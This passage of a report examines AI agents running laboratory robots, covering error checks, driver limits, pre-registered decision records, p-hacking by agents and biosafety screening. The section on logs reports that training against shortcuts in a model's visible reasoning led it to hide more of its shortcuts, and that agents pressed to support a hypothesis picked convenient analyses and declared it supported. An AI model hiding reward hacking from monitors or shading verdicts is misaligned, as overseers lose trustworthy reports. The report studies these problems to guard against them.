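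AEGIS therefore does not let this method stop the robot. It sends images of suspicious wells to Claude Opus 4.7, which decides whether to pause the robot. The laboratory can also have Claude check every well. The team tested both settings on the real robot, with five runs for each planted failure.

| Planted failure | Liquid | Caught when Claude saw suspicious wells | Caught when Claude saw every well |
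|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | not run |

Setty and colleagues estimate that Claude would cost $1.63 per 96-well plate in the first setting and $10.33 in the second. Even the higher cost is small compared with that of the reagents in many plates. But the more expensive setting does not always help. When a tip never filled, Claude tended to look at the last image, in which the tip would also be empty after a successful transfer.

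Water is nearly invisible in a clear plastic tip seen from the side, and so are many buffers and enzyme solutions. The dye results are therefore a poor guide to how AEGIS would perform in an ordinary biology laboratory. A sharper camera would help only partly. Robots from Hamilton and Tecan, which cost $100,000 to $300,000, avoid the problem by measuring pressure inside the pipette, which works whatever the liquid's colour.

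The camera check is also slow. The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed dispense, and the error can spread in that time if the protocol uses the same tip for the next well.

Other camera checks use a vision model to judge whether the bench is ready for a step and whether the step worked. In *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), such a model answered 73.3% of 75 questions correctly, and 82.7% when it could look up reference material. At the higher rate, a 20-step protocol with a check before and after each step would produce about seven wrong answers.

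### When the model reviews its own protocol

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) relies much more on the model's own judgement. It turns a conversation with a chemist into instructions for a large liquid-handling robot called the Big Kahuna. The prompt describes the robot's limits in ordinary language, and no formal schema enforces them. The model then reviews its own protocol, either by answering a series of specific questions or by searching freely for mistakes in up to five rounds. The team acknowledges that this cannot guarantee the protocol obeys the limits. Fixed code converts the protocol into the robot's file format, and a person has to verify it before it runs.

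This kind of review can catch errors that fixed limits allow. One test called for small amounts of ethylene carbonate, which the laboratory had as a 1% solution. Models without extended reasoning treated the solution as pure. To reach 0.2% in a 500-microlitre vial, the robot must add 100 microlitres of the solution, but a model making this mistake would specify 1 microlitre. The robot can dispense either volume, so its limits would not catch the mistake. Reasoning models interpreted the instruction correctly, and an open-ended search for mistakes by a reasoning model cut errors in chemical amounts by 37% in one version of AutoLabs and by more than half in the others. The search also made the list of steps worse, mainly by splitting one addition of water into several.

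The evidence from the physical robot is limited. All five test experiments ran in simulation mode, with the robot's arms still. Only the two simplest, a set of calibration samples and a set of electrolyte solutions, also ran on the moving robot. Both succeeded, in that the robot completed the whole workflow.

An expert who worked with AutoLabs on all five protocols missed some errors in the harder three, including omitted stirring commands and settings applied to the wrong plate. If these were the versions that went through simulation, the simulator didn't catch the errors either, probably because a robot can carry out a reaction without stirring it. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest leaving the strategy to experts and the procedural details to automated validation.

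### Who writes the limits?

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard places the safety limits in the driver. The driver provides simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature, and contains plain-language notes about things the code may not show, such as the weight of a robotic arm. It uses these notes to produce a reference file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what it can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

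Users can write the notes themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. Manufacturers can contribute too. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that limits the speeds and angles at which an AI system may move a heavy arm. A manufacturer probably knows best what would damage the arm, but only the laboratory knows that there is a rack of glass bottles beside it. The interview is convenient, but if the agent forgets to ask about the bottles, a later agent could drive the arm into them. A sensible precaution is for a person to send a command slightly beyond each limit, with nothing breakable nearby, and confirm that the driver rejects it. The laboratory also has to stop agents from editing the notes afterwards.

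The standard also lets an agent write a script that combines many driver commands and runs without the model. Anthropic describes Claude repeatedly adjusting a laser and checking the beam with a camera until it understood the effect of each change, then writing a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command. QuEra's laser script came about in much the same way.

This pattern suits a model that is clever but unpredictable, because people can read a fixed script and test it hundreds of times before relying on it. QuEra's 700 trials are evidence about the same program that will run, whereas 700 trials of an agent may provide little evidence about the next version of the model. But the script cannot reason about a situation its author did not foresee, such as a replaced mirror. Approving a script also means approving every command in it, so the driver's limits must still apply to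 each one. In supervised runs, VERID ties the operator's approval to the exact script that passed its checks, so the agent cannot swap in a different one.

Writing these limits may soon have legal consequences in Europe, where Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to The Next Web, the rules will then cover AI-based safety functions and machinery whose behaviour evolves by itself for the first time. The Next Web argues that a file limiting an arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may have created a regulated safety component. It adds that a manufacturer's own declaration of conformity will no longer be enough for products in high-risk categories, which an outside body will have to assess.

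This is a journalist's interpretation, and it may not apply to every set of limits. A fixed list of maximum speeds contains no AI and does not evolve, even if an AI system has to obey it, so it might count as an ordinary safety component. Limits that a model adjusts as it learns seem more likely to need outside assessment. The article uses a robotic arm as its example and does not discuss research equipment, so a laboratory would first need to find out whether the regulation covers its machines.

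### Bad experiments that pass every check

A request can satisfy the schema, the state machine, the simulator and the driver and still waste a plate. For example, filling all 96 wells with the same useless recipe would break none of their usual rules. The Toronto software also lacked a check for this kind of waste.

These checks are also weak at recognising chemical hazards. A pipette can safely dispense bleach or acid, but mixing the two releases chlorine gas. VERID's design includes rules against dangerous combinations, but Google's tests used dye and water, so they didn't trigger those rules. Such rules work only if somebody has listed the combination and the digital twin has the right contents for every tube, so they fail if a tube is mislabelled.

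Software can make sure that a plate has controls, as Ginkgo's schema did by reserving wells for them, and AEGIS can check that a dirty tip does not touch them. Checking that they are the right controls is much harder. Google's aptamer team discovered its sticky molecules by testing them on bare beads. A plate without bare beads could have passed every check in this section unless somebody had already known to require them. BioProAgent has a language model review the controls in each draft, but that still relies on a model's judgement.

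The tenfold error in the enzyme request is easier to catch. If the laboratory had recorded the intended volume, 2 microlitres, where the agent could not edit it, the software would only have needed to compare the requested volume with that record.

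## What should be written down before a batch runs?

A decision record states what a laboratory will run, why, what it predicts and what it will do after each outcome. The intended enzyme volume would be one line in this record. A record is pre-registered if the laboratory fixes and time-stamps it before the results exist, so that later changes are visible. Pre-registration is fairly easy with batches, because nobody can change the experiment once the plate is in the incubator.

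Medicine adopted preregistration early. The American register of clinical trials opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Psychologists took up preregistration more widely after a 2015 project repeated a large set of published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large.

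### Choosing the analysis or the hypothesis afterwards

Pre-registration exposes p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting one that gives the desired answer. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. If a laboratory runs 20 independent analyses on data that contain no real effect, the probability that at least one comes out significant is

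1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Analyses of the same plate overlap, so the true figure is usually lower. But the analyst has many choices, such as whether to use means or medians, which control to subtract and whether to leave out the edge wells. Each option may be defensible, and people often p-hack without realising it.

Agents can do the same, but faster. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that analysed data on nut-cracking rates. One statistical model showed an effect of sex (p = 0.012) but none of age or of receiving help, and another showed no significant effects. The agent answered "Yes" when asked whether there was a relationship. It had a respectable reason for using the model with the positive result, which makes this kind of fault hard to spot afterwards.

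It is unclear how often agents analyze data selectively. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that selective analysis depends on the model and the context, and that two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound. This is good evidence that the agents are competent, but an agent can still pick the most convenient of several sound analyses.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told coding agents to look for the defensible analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. This instruction barely changed one agent's estimates but did change its verdicts. Twelve of its 20 plans gave no criterion for reaching a verdict, and the agent declared the hypothesis supported in at least 10 of those 12 runs. Under ordinary instructions, 9 of 20 plans lacked a criterion, and the agent declared support in only 2 of those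 9 runs. The pressure affected how the agent went from estimate to verdict, which a one-sentence criterion written beforehand could have settled.

Pre-registration also exposes HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"), in which a researcher presents a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as one made beforehand. *Reproducibility* (2025) links this to hindsight bias, since an explanation invented to fit the data can feel like a prediction.

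The GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo is a good example of how to avoid HARKing. When people asked GPT-5 late in the campaign to draw lessons from the results, it noted that Step 5 recipes containing spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes got spermidine, so those recipes may also have had better buffers or more phosphate. Smith and colleagues present such observations as plausible ideas that still need testing, whereas writing the campaign up as a test of spermidine would have been HARKing.

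### The best of 78 equal recipes

A batch can produce a false winner even if everyone behaves impeccably. Suppose a 384-well plate holds 78 recipes in four replicates each, as GPT-5's plates did, with 17% variation between replicates. Suppose also that all 78 recipes are equally good. The average for each recipe then has a standard error of

17% ÷ √4 = 8.5%

The highest of 78 independent, normally distributed averages lies about 2.4 standard errors above their mean. The apparent winner therefore beats the plate average by about

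2.4 × 8.5% ≈ 20%

through chance alone. An agent that reads only the ranking would report a 20% improvement and build the next round around it. An ordinary significance test would make things worse, because a recipe that somebody had singled out beforehand would score this high only about 1% of the time. The test takes no account of the other 77 recipes.

A retest removes the false lead if the laboratory has committed beforehand to judging the winner by the new measurements alone. The new errors are independent of the old ones, so the expected lead falls to zero, and four fresh wells have only about a 1% chance of showing a 20% lead again. Averaging the old and new results would leave half of the false lead. Without the commitment, a laboratory that dislikes the retest result can blame the new wells and try again.

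Real recipes differ in quality, so the top-scoring recipe is often a good one whose score is too high. If the true yields had a standard deviation of 10%, the top recipe would appear about 31% better than average but would actually be about 18% better.

Smith and colleagues retested their best recipes in 96-well plates and 2-millilitre tubes, and the order changed. Of the six finalists, the one with the highest yield in 384-well plates came fifth in tubes. The recipe behind the headline figure of $422 per gram had the lowest yield of the six in 384-well plates. The change is probably not mainly due to chance, because the reactions get more oxygen in tubes. Since each format can have a different winner, a decision record should name the format that will be used to choose the winner. The top three recipes in tubes cost $422, $425 and $430 per gram, which is too close to rank when the best one's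 yield has a standard error of about 5%. An error of that size is much too small to explain the saving over Jewett's $698.

### A record for one plate

The specimen below is for a plate of the same kind. R0 is the laboratory's current best recipe, and the details are invented.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Does any of 78 new recipes make at least 15% more protein per litre than R0, at no higher cost? |
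| Reason | R0 may lose yield as the reaction turns acidic, so each new recipe changes the buffer or the phosphate. |
| Candidates rejected | More DNA: likely to work but too expensive. Enzymes that regenerate energy: no supplier. Only 39 recipes, in eight replicates: more precise but covers half as many ideas. |
| Prediction | The best recipe really makes 10% more than R0 (80% interval: 0 to 20%). Chance that any recipe passes the retest: 30%. |
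| Layout and controls | Four wells per recipe, 12 wells of R0 and 12 wells without DNA, all in random positions. 48 wells of pure protein in known amounts. |
| Exclusion rules | Exclude a well only if the dispenser reports a failed transfer. Drop any recipe with fewer than three wells left. Reject the plate if the R0 wells vary by more than 30%, or if the wells without DNA give more than 5% of R0's signal. |
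| If the plate fails | Rank nothing. Find the fault and repeat the plate once. |
| If the plate passes | Claim nothing yet. Retest the top four recipes and R0 on a new plate with fresh stocks, 16 wells each, in random positions. |
| If a recipe beats R0 by 15% or more in the retest | Adopt the best such recipe. Report only the retest figures. |
| If none does | Keep R0. Change the energy source in the next round. |
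| Stopping rule | One valid screening plate and one retest. No extra wells for near misses. |
| Earlier attempts | Three drafts of this plan; one pilot plate, with its results attached. |
| Model version | Exact model name and snapshot date, software version and full prompt, as attached. |
| Approver | R. Haas, assay scientist |
| Time stamp | 3 December 2026, 09:14 UTC, before release of the batch |

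The retest threshold is based on the standard error of the difference between a recipe and R0, which is 17% × √(1/16 + 1/16), or 6%. At this threshold, a recipe no better than R0 would pass less than 1% of the time, while one that is really 25% better would pass more than 90% of the time.

The exclusion rules are based on events unrelated to how well a recipe performed, as is the Toronto team's rule about the reference compound. A rule such as "exclude obvious outliers" would let the analyst decide which results to believe.

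The stopping rule prevents another form of p-hacking. If a laboratory applies the 5% test after each of five equal batches of data and stops as soon as it gets a significant result, its chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

Vaccaro recommends recording the exact model version because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. The full prompt should be recorded too. In a simulation, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions with different models, prompts and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. Vaccaro's template also asks for the history of pilot tests. A researcher who tried 15 prompts may have chosen the one that gave the expected result, so readers need to know about the others, although trying them is not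 misconduct.

The record should also include the list of tested recipes. In *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development*, Ventura (2026) finds that studies of designed antimicrobial molecules are strongest when they report every candidate tested. A paper that listed only successes would look the same whether six of eight candidates had worked or six of 800.

Predictions become more useful as records accumulate. After 50 plates, the laboratory can check whether events the agent gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, and so judge how far to trust the agent's stated confidence.

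### Freezing and amending the record

A laboratory can freeze a record by computing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing "15%" to "12%" in the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The laboratory keeps the file and sends the hash to an outside body, which timestamps and stores it. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check it against the stored one. A company can also publish the hash immediately while keeping its recipes secret.

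A hash proves that a record has not changed, but a laboratory could still freeze ten records with ten different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the laboratory can number its records and include the previous record's hash in each new one, so that a missing record leaves a visible gap. The software that releases batches can also refuse any plate that lacks a frozen record.

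Plans contain mistakes, so the laboratory also needs a way to amend them. Each amendment should record who made the change, when and why, and whether they had already seen any results. If they had, the affected conclusion becomes a new hypothesis, and the laboratory needs another plate to test it. Informal changes also need amendments. Otherwise the record no longer describes the experiment, as happened in Toronto when the budget changed outside the approval.

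Before running the experiments in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) published the predictions, the pass marks and a fixed decision rule with three possible verdicts: pass, clean negative and "cannot answer". The experiments were small simulated economies whose participants were instances of Claude Opus 4.8, not wet-laboratory work.

One prediction was about populations whose members keep pursuing different goals, which Qian defined as populations with a variance of at least 5.31. The highest variance in 72 runs was 4.85, so the rule returned "cannot answer". Without that third verdict, Qian might have reported the prediction as false even though no run had met the conditions for testing it. Another prediction passed narrowly, with a worst error of 0.046 against a limit of 0.05, and a reader can take that pass seriously only because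 Qian set the limit before the runs.

Qian made three amendments, each before the runs it affected. One corrected a definition that had made one of the predictions impossible to satisfy.

### Records, logs and explanations

Laboratories that use agents already store a great deal of text, but most of it serves other purposes.

| | Decision record | Execution log | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
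| Written | Before the batch runs | As the machines work | At any time |
| Source | An agent or person drafts it and a person approves it | Software outside the model | The model |
| Good evidence of | What the laboratory committed itself to | What the machines received and reported | What might be worth investigating |
| Poor evidence of | Whether the machines followed the plan | Why anyone chose the experiment | Why the model acted as it did |

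An execution log may also not show accurately what happened in the well. Xu and colleagues distinguish the conditions the software commanded, those the machine produced and those an instrument observed. A log that records only commands would therefore miss a silent failure.

Logs are also misleading if they leave out failures. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) studied agents that ran machine-learning experiments, again without a wet laboratory. In one test, a log of only the successful trials omitted 43 of 50 trials. In another, all 120 trials failed, so such a log would have been empty. Wong's software opens an entry before each trial starts, so even a trial that crashes is recorded. It also selects which results to keep, and the model cannot override the selection. But even a complete log of trials would not show whether the laboratory had predicted its best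 result or found it by chance.

A model's explanation can help researchers decide what to investigate, as when GPT-5 noted the variation between replicates in its notebook entries. The entries were weaker as predictions, because GPT-5 proposed more than 20 extra reagents and the best recipes used only several of them.

Explanations are much weaker evidence of whether a model did its work honestly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, that penalised shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly. The training process also had access to the model's written reasoning, so the penalty applied to what the model wrote as well as what it did. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of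 shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less.

Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of its runs and never falsely admits to one. If it fails to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts, a run with no admission has a 1.2% chance of containing one. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the chance is 3.9%. An admission is therefore worth reading, but the absence of one is only modestly reassuring. Google's run did not involve laboratory work, but a laboratory could accidentally create the same incentive. If its staff reject every plan in which the agent admits to a weak control, and a developer later trains a model on those decisions, the model may learn to leave out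 the admission.

Zhu and Cai would count an agent's success as verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. A decision record can meet that standard even when an agent drafts it. The agent's stated reason for a plate may be no more reliable than any other explanation it gives, but the prediction and the retest threshold don't depend on that reason, and the measurements can prove them wrong.

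### What had A-Lab made?

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led to a long dispute over what counted as success. It made inorganic powders, using machine-learning software to plan the experiments and interpret the results. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days it made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%. Chemistry World later covered a critique that concluded A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

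The argument was partly about the word "new" and partly about whether A-Lab had correctly identified what it made. A-Lab relied on X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal by how it scatters X-rays, but similar structures can produce similar patterns.

In an *Author Correction* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, which confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The count fell from 41 to 36, or about 62% of the original targets. The paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

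The correction and the critique can both be right about novelty, since a compound can be new to software and familiar to chemists. In a decision record, the team could have defined a new material as one absent from a named database on a given date, stated how closely a diffraction pattern had to match, and named a second test to settle unclear cases. It could then have proved what it meant by "new" instead of explaining it two years after publication. The record would not have made the diffraction test more reliable, but outside chemists could have used it to point out the test's weaknesses before the robots started.

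### Do decision records improve laboratory decisions?

No published experiment appears to have given frozen decision records to some laboratory agents and withheld them from others. Vaccaro notes that in research on people, pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Pre-registration would produce this pattern if it reduces false positives. But researchers usually choose whether to pre-register, so the pattern could also arise because more careful researchers do so more often.

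The closest test with agents, *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), took place in a simulated reactor laboratory. Before each experiment, its agent fixes which results would support its hypothesis and which would count against it. An unclear result counts as neither. The observation that first suggested a hypothesis is never enough to establish it, which guards directly against HARKing. The agent completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones, while the rival agents completed none. However, it differed from its rivals in several other ways, so fixing the criteria in advance may explain only a little of its advantage.

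*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests a related idea in research that uses language models to label data. Researchers fix the procedure first and then run it on the next model released, much as a laboratory might retest a recipe on a new plate. This reduced p-hacking, but at least one of the hacked procedures still worked on four of the six later models. A laboratory retest also gives little protection if it repeats the original bias. The same faulty stock could make the wrong recipe look best again, so the specimen record calls for fresh stocks.

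A laboratory could easily test the effect of decision records. It could have one agent plan 40 plates and freeze a decision record for a random half of them. Somebody who doesn't know which plates had records would then retest every claimed winner. The laboratory could compare how many claims held up in each group and how much the reagents cost.

### Room for surprises

A common objection to pre-registration is that it stifles exploration, because discoveries often begin with something nobody predicted. For example, nicotinamide was not on GPT-5's list of priority reagents, but GPT-5 tried it anyway, and all six of the best recipes contained it.

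A decision record does not have to prevent this. In Vaccaro's template, researchers label each analysis as confirmatory if it tests a hypothesis stated in advance, or exploratory if it looks for new ones. The specimen plate is almost entirely exploratory, so it can include any recipe the agent chooses, and only the retest has to follow a strict rule. Plans can also change between rounds. Google's aptamer team was right to redefine a hit when its controls showed that the molecules stuck to almost everything, and the third round then served as a fresh test of the new definition.

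The objection is stronger when it concerns the time people need to read the records. An agent can write a record in seconds, but nobody will read 480 long ones carefully. A plate that leads only to another plate may need just a question, a prediction and an exclusion rule. A full record makes more sense when the result will lead to a public claim or an expensive next step.

Strict thresholds also discard small gains, several of which could add up to a large improvement. In the specimen retest, a recipe that is truly 10% better than R0 would pass only about one time in five. The laboratory can still start the next round from such a recipe if it fails the retest, as long as it doesn't report the recipe as an improvement.

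## How should dangerous experiments be screened before an agent runs them?

A careful decision record can describe an experiment that should never take place. Suppose an agent needs to dry 96 samples dissolved in ethanol and plans to leave the open plate on a heater overnight, on an ordinary bench. The robot can do this without error, because the plate fits, the temperature is within the heater's limits and every well will be dry by morning. But ethanol vapour can catch fire, and the bench has no fume hood to carry it away. Somebody should refuse the plan or move the heater to a suitable ventilated enclosure.

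Screening has to check separately whether the machine will run the protocol correctly, whether the experiment could injure people or damage the laboratory, and whether somebody could misuse the product.

| Proposed experiment | Will the machine run it correctly? | Could it cause an accident? | Could somebody misuse the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ethanol samples on an open heater | Yes | Yes | No |
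| Read a plate that nobody has put in the reader | No | Unlikely | No |
| Make DNA that matches part of a dangerous virus | Yes | Unlikely | Possibly |

In this section, operational safety concerns the first question. Biologists call protection against accidents biosafety and protection against theft or deliberate misuse biosecurity. The two overlap in practice. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* gives the example of controlling who may handle dangerous material, which makes deliberate release harder and also prevents accidents, because only trained people get access.

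Simulators and driver limits mostly address the first question. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, warn that an agent can follow every step of a synthesis correctly and still produce a toxic gas, which an experienced chemist would often have foreseen. They also distinguish users who intend harm from users who have an innocent goal but a dangerous plan. Asking about intentions doesn't catch the second group, which includes the person who wanted the ethanol samples dried.

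Some of an agent's hazardous choices may come from its training data. The University of York's *York study warns AI synthesis tools could lock-in toxic solvent use* (2026) reports that tools trained on chemistry patents could make it harder for the field to stop relying on hazardous solvents. Plans that use those solvents may well work, since chemists have used them for years, so a screen that checks only whether the chemistry works would let them through.

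### AutoDNA's eight days of work

At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose results appeared in *Nature* in November 2026, a user types a request in ordinary language. A planning agent then coordinates other agents that search the literature, manage reagents, design the procedure, write code, control the hardware and propose hypotheses, according to 新浪网's news report *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026).

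In an earlier preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain how a request reaches the machines. The planner drafts several procedures and drops any that need reagents the laboratory doesn't have. A second agent turns the remaining procedures into code, using simple commands it compiled from the instruments' manuals. For example, a thermal cycler, which heats and cools small tubes, has one command to set the temperature and one to start. A third agent schedules and runs the work. When two experiments needed the same heater, the agents rewrote one to use the thermal cycler instead.

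The published system coordinated more than 20 types of instrument. It tested samples for African swine fever virus and found a cancer-related mutation in a clinical sample. It also improved a method for making DNA with enzymes until the average yield per step reached 97.8%, about the same as human experts had published. In its longest reported run, it stored a digital message in 78 strands of DNA, sequenced them and recovered the message exactly. This took about 203.5 hours (eight and a half days) and 11,382 hardware operations, an average of one every 64 seconds.

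During that run, people mainly cleared away waste and refilled reagents and supplies when the system prompted them. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that, over the whole project, people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. AutoDNA's agents therefore ran a laboratory that experts had set up and continued to maintain.

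Before using the instruments, AutoDNA runs its code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and labware positions. In one experiment, the simulation caught code that would have measured fluorescence before the sample container was in the instrument. This kind of check is useful, but the ethanol plan could pass it because everything in that plan is in the right place.

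### The argument over AutoDNA

Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, worries that people may supervise AutoDNA too little. He told *Nature*'s news service, in remarks quoted by Turner, that whoever sets up the work can't keep track of it afterwards, and that a human needs to stay "in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan with explicit steps for human authorisation, and that people would be able to monitor and pause experiments.

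Chen's reply concedes much of Lucks's point. Nobody can sensibly approve an operation every 64 seconds for eight days, so Lucks's demand is workable only if people approve something larger, such as the whole experiment. Chen's authorisation steps could provide that approval. But a person who approves an experiment without asking what it makes, or who watches it only for mechanical faults, adds little protection against misuse.

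James Zou, who studies biomedical data science at Stanford, wrote in a commentary published with the paper that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." Zou sees value in simulation, but considers screening proposed experiments a key safeguard as more people gain access to autonomous laboratories. Turner agrees, and would add access controls and good records of who authorised the work. Delley and colleagues describe how Google's VERID design also treats hardware safety, human oversight and biosecurity as separate layers.

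The experiments that AutoDNA reported give little cause for alarm. They used only nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and did not manipulate cells or animals. In the preprint's version of the data-storage run, each strand was eight letters long, far too short to encode a protein. Turner points out that the *Nature* paper doesn't show that novices could do dangerous biology with the system, or measure how much it would help them. Lucks's objection applies more strongly to a later laboratory that handles living organisms and accepts requests from strangers.

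### Giving information and doing the work

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the many biosecurity debates about what a chatbot might tell someone confuse giving information with doing scientific work. A person who receives instructions still has to find equipment and do the experiment, but an agent connected to a robotic laboratory can also do some of that work.

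According to the position paper, agents are getting better at long plans and at running robotic workflows. They are still weak at interpreting ambiguous physical feedback, at open-ended troubleshooting, and at tacit laboratory skills, which people learn by practice and struggle to write down. Claude's repeated retries in the foaming protein solution at Genentech fit this description. *Safe(r) self-driving labs #1*, an essay by an author with wet-laboratory experience, similarly says that people spend years working out how to adapt manual procedures to Opentrons robots.

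If this is right, agents help a group with a well-equipped automated laboratory far more than a person with only a laptop. The position paper's near-term concerns are therefore particular groups with access to particular facilities, especially well-funded non-state groups, and some kinds of agricultural misuse. It recommends stronger screening of DNA synthesis, better disease surveillance and more investment in AI-assisted defence.

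An agent's weaknesses matter less when a laboratory's own staff make up for them. With AutoDNA, for example, the person who requests an experiment may have no bench skills, but the people who prepared the reagents and repaired the machines do. An honest technician could therefore unknowingly help a stranger do something harmful. This is a good reason to screen experiments at the laboratory, where whoever controls the robots can refuse to run a plan, whichever model wrote it.

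### Screening the request

Screening can begin with the user's request. An earlier version of *Risks of AI Scientists* (Tang et al., 2024) describes how ChemCrow's safety tool reviewed users' requests to keep the agent from making hazardous chemicals. Another system, CLAIRify, constrained the order of steps in a synthesis. SciGuard, a later safeguard, runs on top of a model and checks both questions and responses. It analyses the user's intent and consults guidelines, chemical-safety databases and regulations before deciding whether to let an answer through (Nanowerk, 2025).

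A laboratory has to screen both the user's initial request and the finished protocol, including the quantities and how the protocol fits with the rest of the project. A request for "the most stable formulation" contains no dangerous wording, but the agent may then choose a hazardous ingredient. The screen should also run outside the agent that wrote the plan. If the same model proposes an experiment and checks its safety, a gap in its knowledge can affect both decisions.

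### Screening reagents and sequences

Software can check the substances that will go into the wells, whatever the user's stated purpose. *SciToolAgent* (2025) describes an agent whose safety module checked the predicted product of a reaction, 4-chlorophenol, and warned that it was toxic and needed careful handling. ReAct and Reflexion, used for comparison, made no such check.

A toxicity warning is only a first step, because ordinary chemistry involves many toxic substances, including the p-toluidine on the Toronto plate. Liu and colleagues put 0.1 millilitres of a 20-millimolar solution in each reaction well, or about 0.2 milligrams of p-toluidine. A trained chemist can handle that amount safely with ordinary precautions. A request for a thousand times as much would need further review, even though the reaction would be the same. A useful rule is therefore based on the substance, the amount,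 the temperature and the surrounding equipment.

Rules about dangerous mixtures are easier to write when the list of permitted reagents is short. With n reagents, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

so 50 reagents make 1,225 pairs, which a chemist could review with the help of a database. With 500 reagents there are 124,750. Ginkgo's list of permitted reagents kept GPT-5's designs within a set that people had chosen, and a list like that can limit hazards as well as mistakes. Pairs don't cover everything, because some hazards need three ingredients or appear only on heating, but reviewing them is a manageable first step.

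The usual check on DNA takes place at the company that makes it to order, which can compare each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and verify the customer before shipping. A laboratory that makes its own DNA, as AutoDNA does, needs an equivalent check in its own software before synthesis. The result should go to someone who can interpret it, because a match may come from a harmless gene that many related organisms share.

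### Screening the user

A request that is routine from a vaccine laboratory can be worrying from an anonymous account. A laboratory can verify a user's identity and employer, ask what the work is for, and limit each person to certain kinds of experiment. The Toronto system has the basic features needed for this. Users must log in and can reach only the campaigns and records they have permission to see. The software attributes every action to the authenticated owner of the project room, so every request from an agent is linked to a named person.

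Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, already do some screening in the normal course of business. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* quotes Tessa Alexanian, who describes getting started with one as more like "establish a client relationship" than opening an account and placing an order. Staff who talk to a customer for weeks have a chance to notice that something is wrong. If laboratories replace those conversations with a text box, they will need to add a deliberate check.

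User screening should also cover competence. GovAI is concerned about under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who may mean no harm but lack the capacity to work safely with dangerous material. Most of them would pass a background check. Tang and colleagues propose formal training and licensing for users and audits of usage logs, which would address this group better. However, licensing would also slow down the non-specialists whom systems such as AutoDNA are meant to serve. A reasonable compromise is to require little of users running a standard test on harmless samples and much more of those working with living organisms.

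### Screening the facility

A protocol that is safe in one room may be unsafe in another. The ethanol plan needs a ventilated enclosure, and work with an infectious organism needs a laboratory with the right containment. Laboratories commonly use four biosafety levels, from basic precautions at level 1 to maximum containment at level 4. Software can compare an experiment's requirements with a record of what each room has, and block work from going to a room that doesn't meet them. Somebody has to keep the record current, because it may still list a fume hood that broke last week.

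Screening also has to cover risks to people in the lab. In AutoDNA's long run, technicians cleared waste from an experiment that agents had planned. They needed to know what the waste contained to handle it safely, but if an agent changes the recipe overnight, a label written the day before can be wrong.

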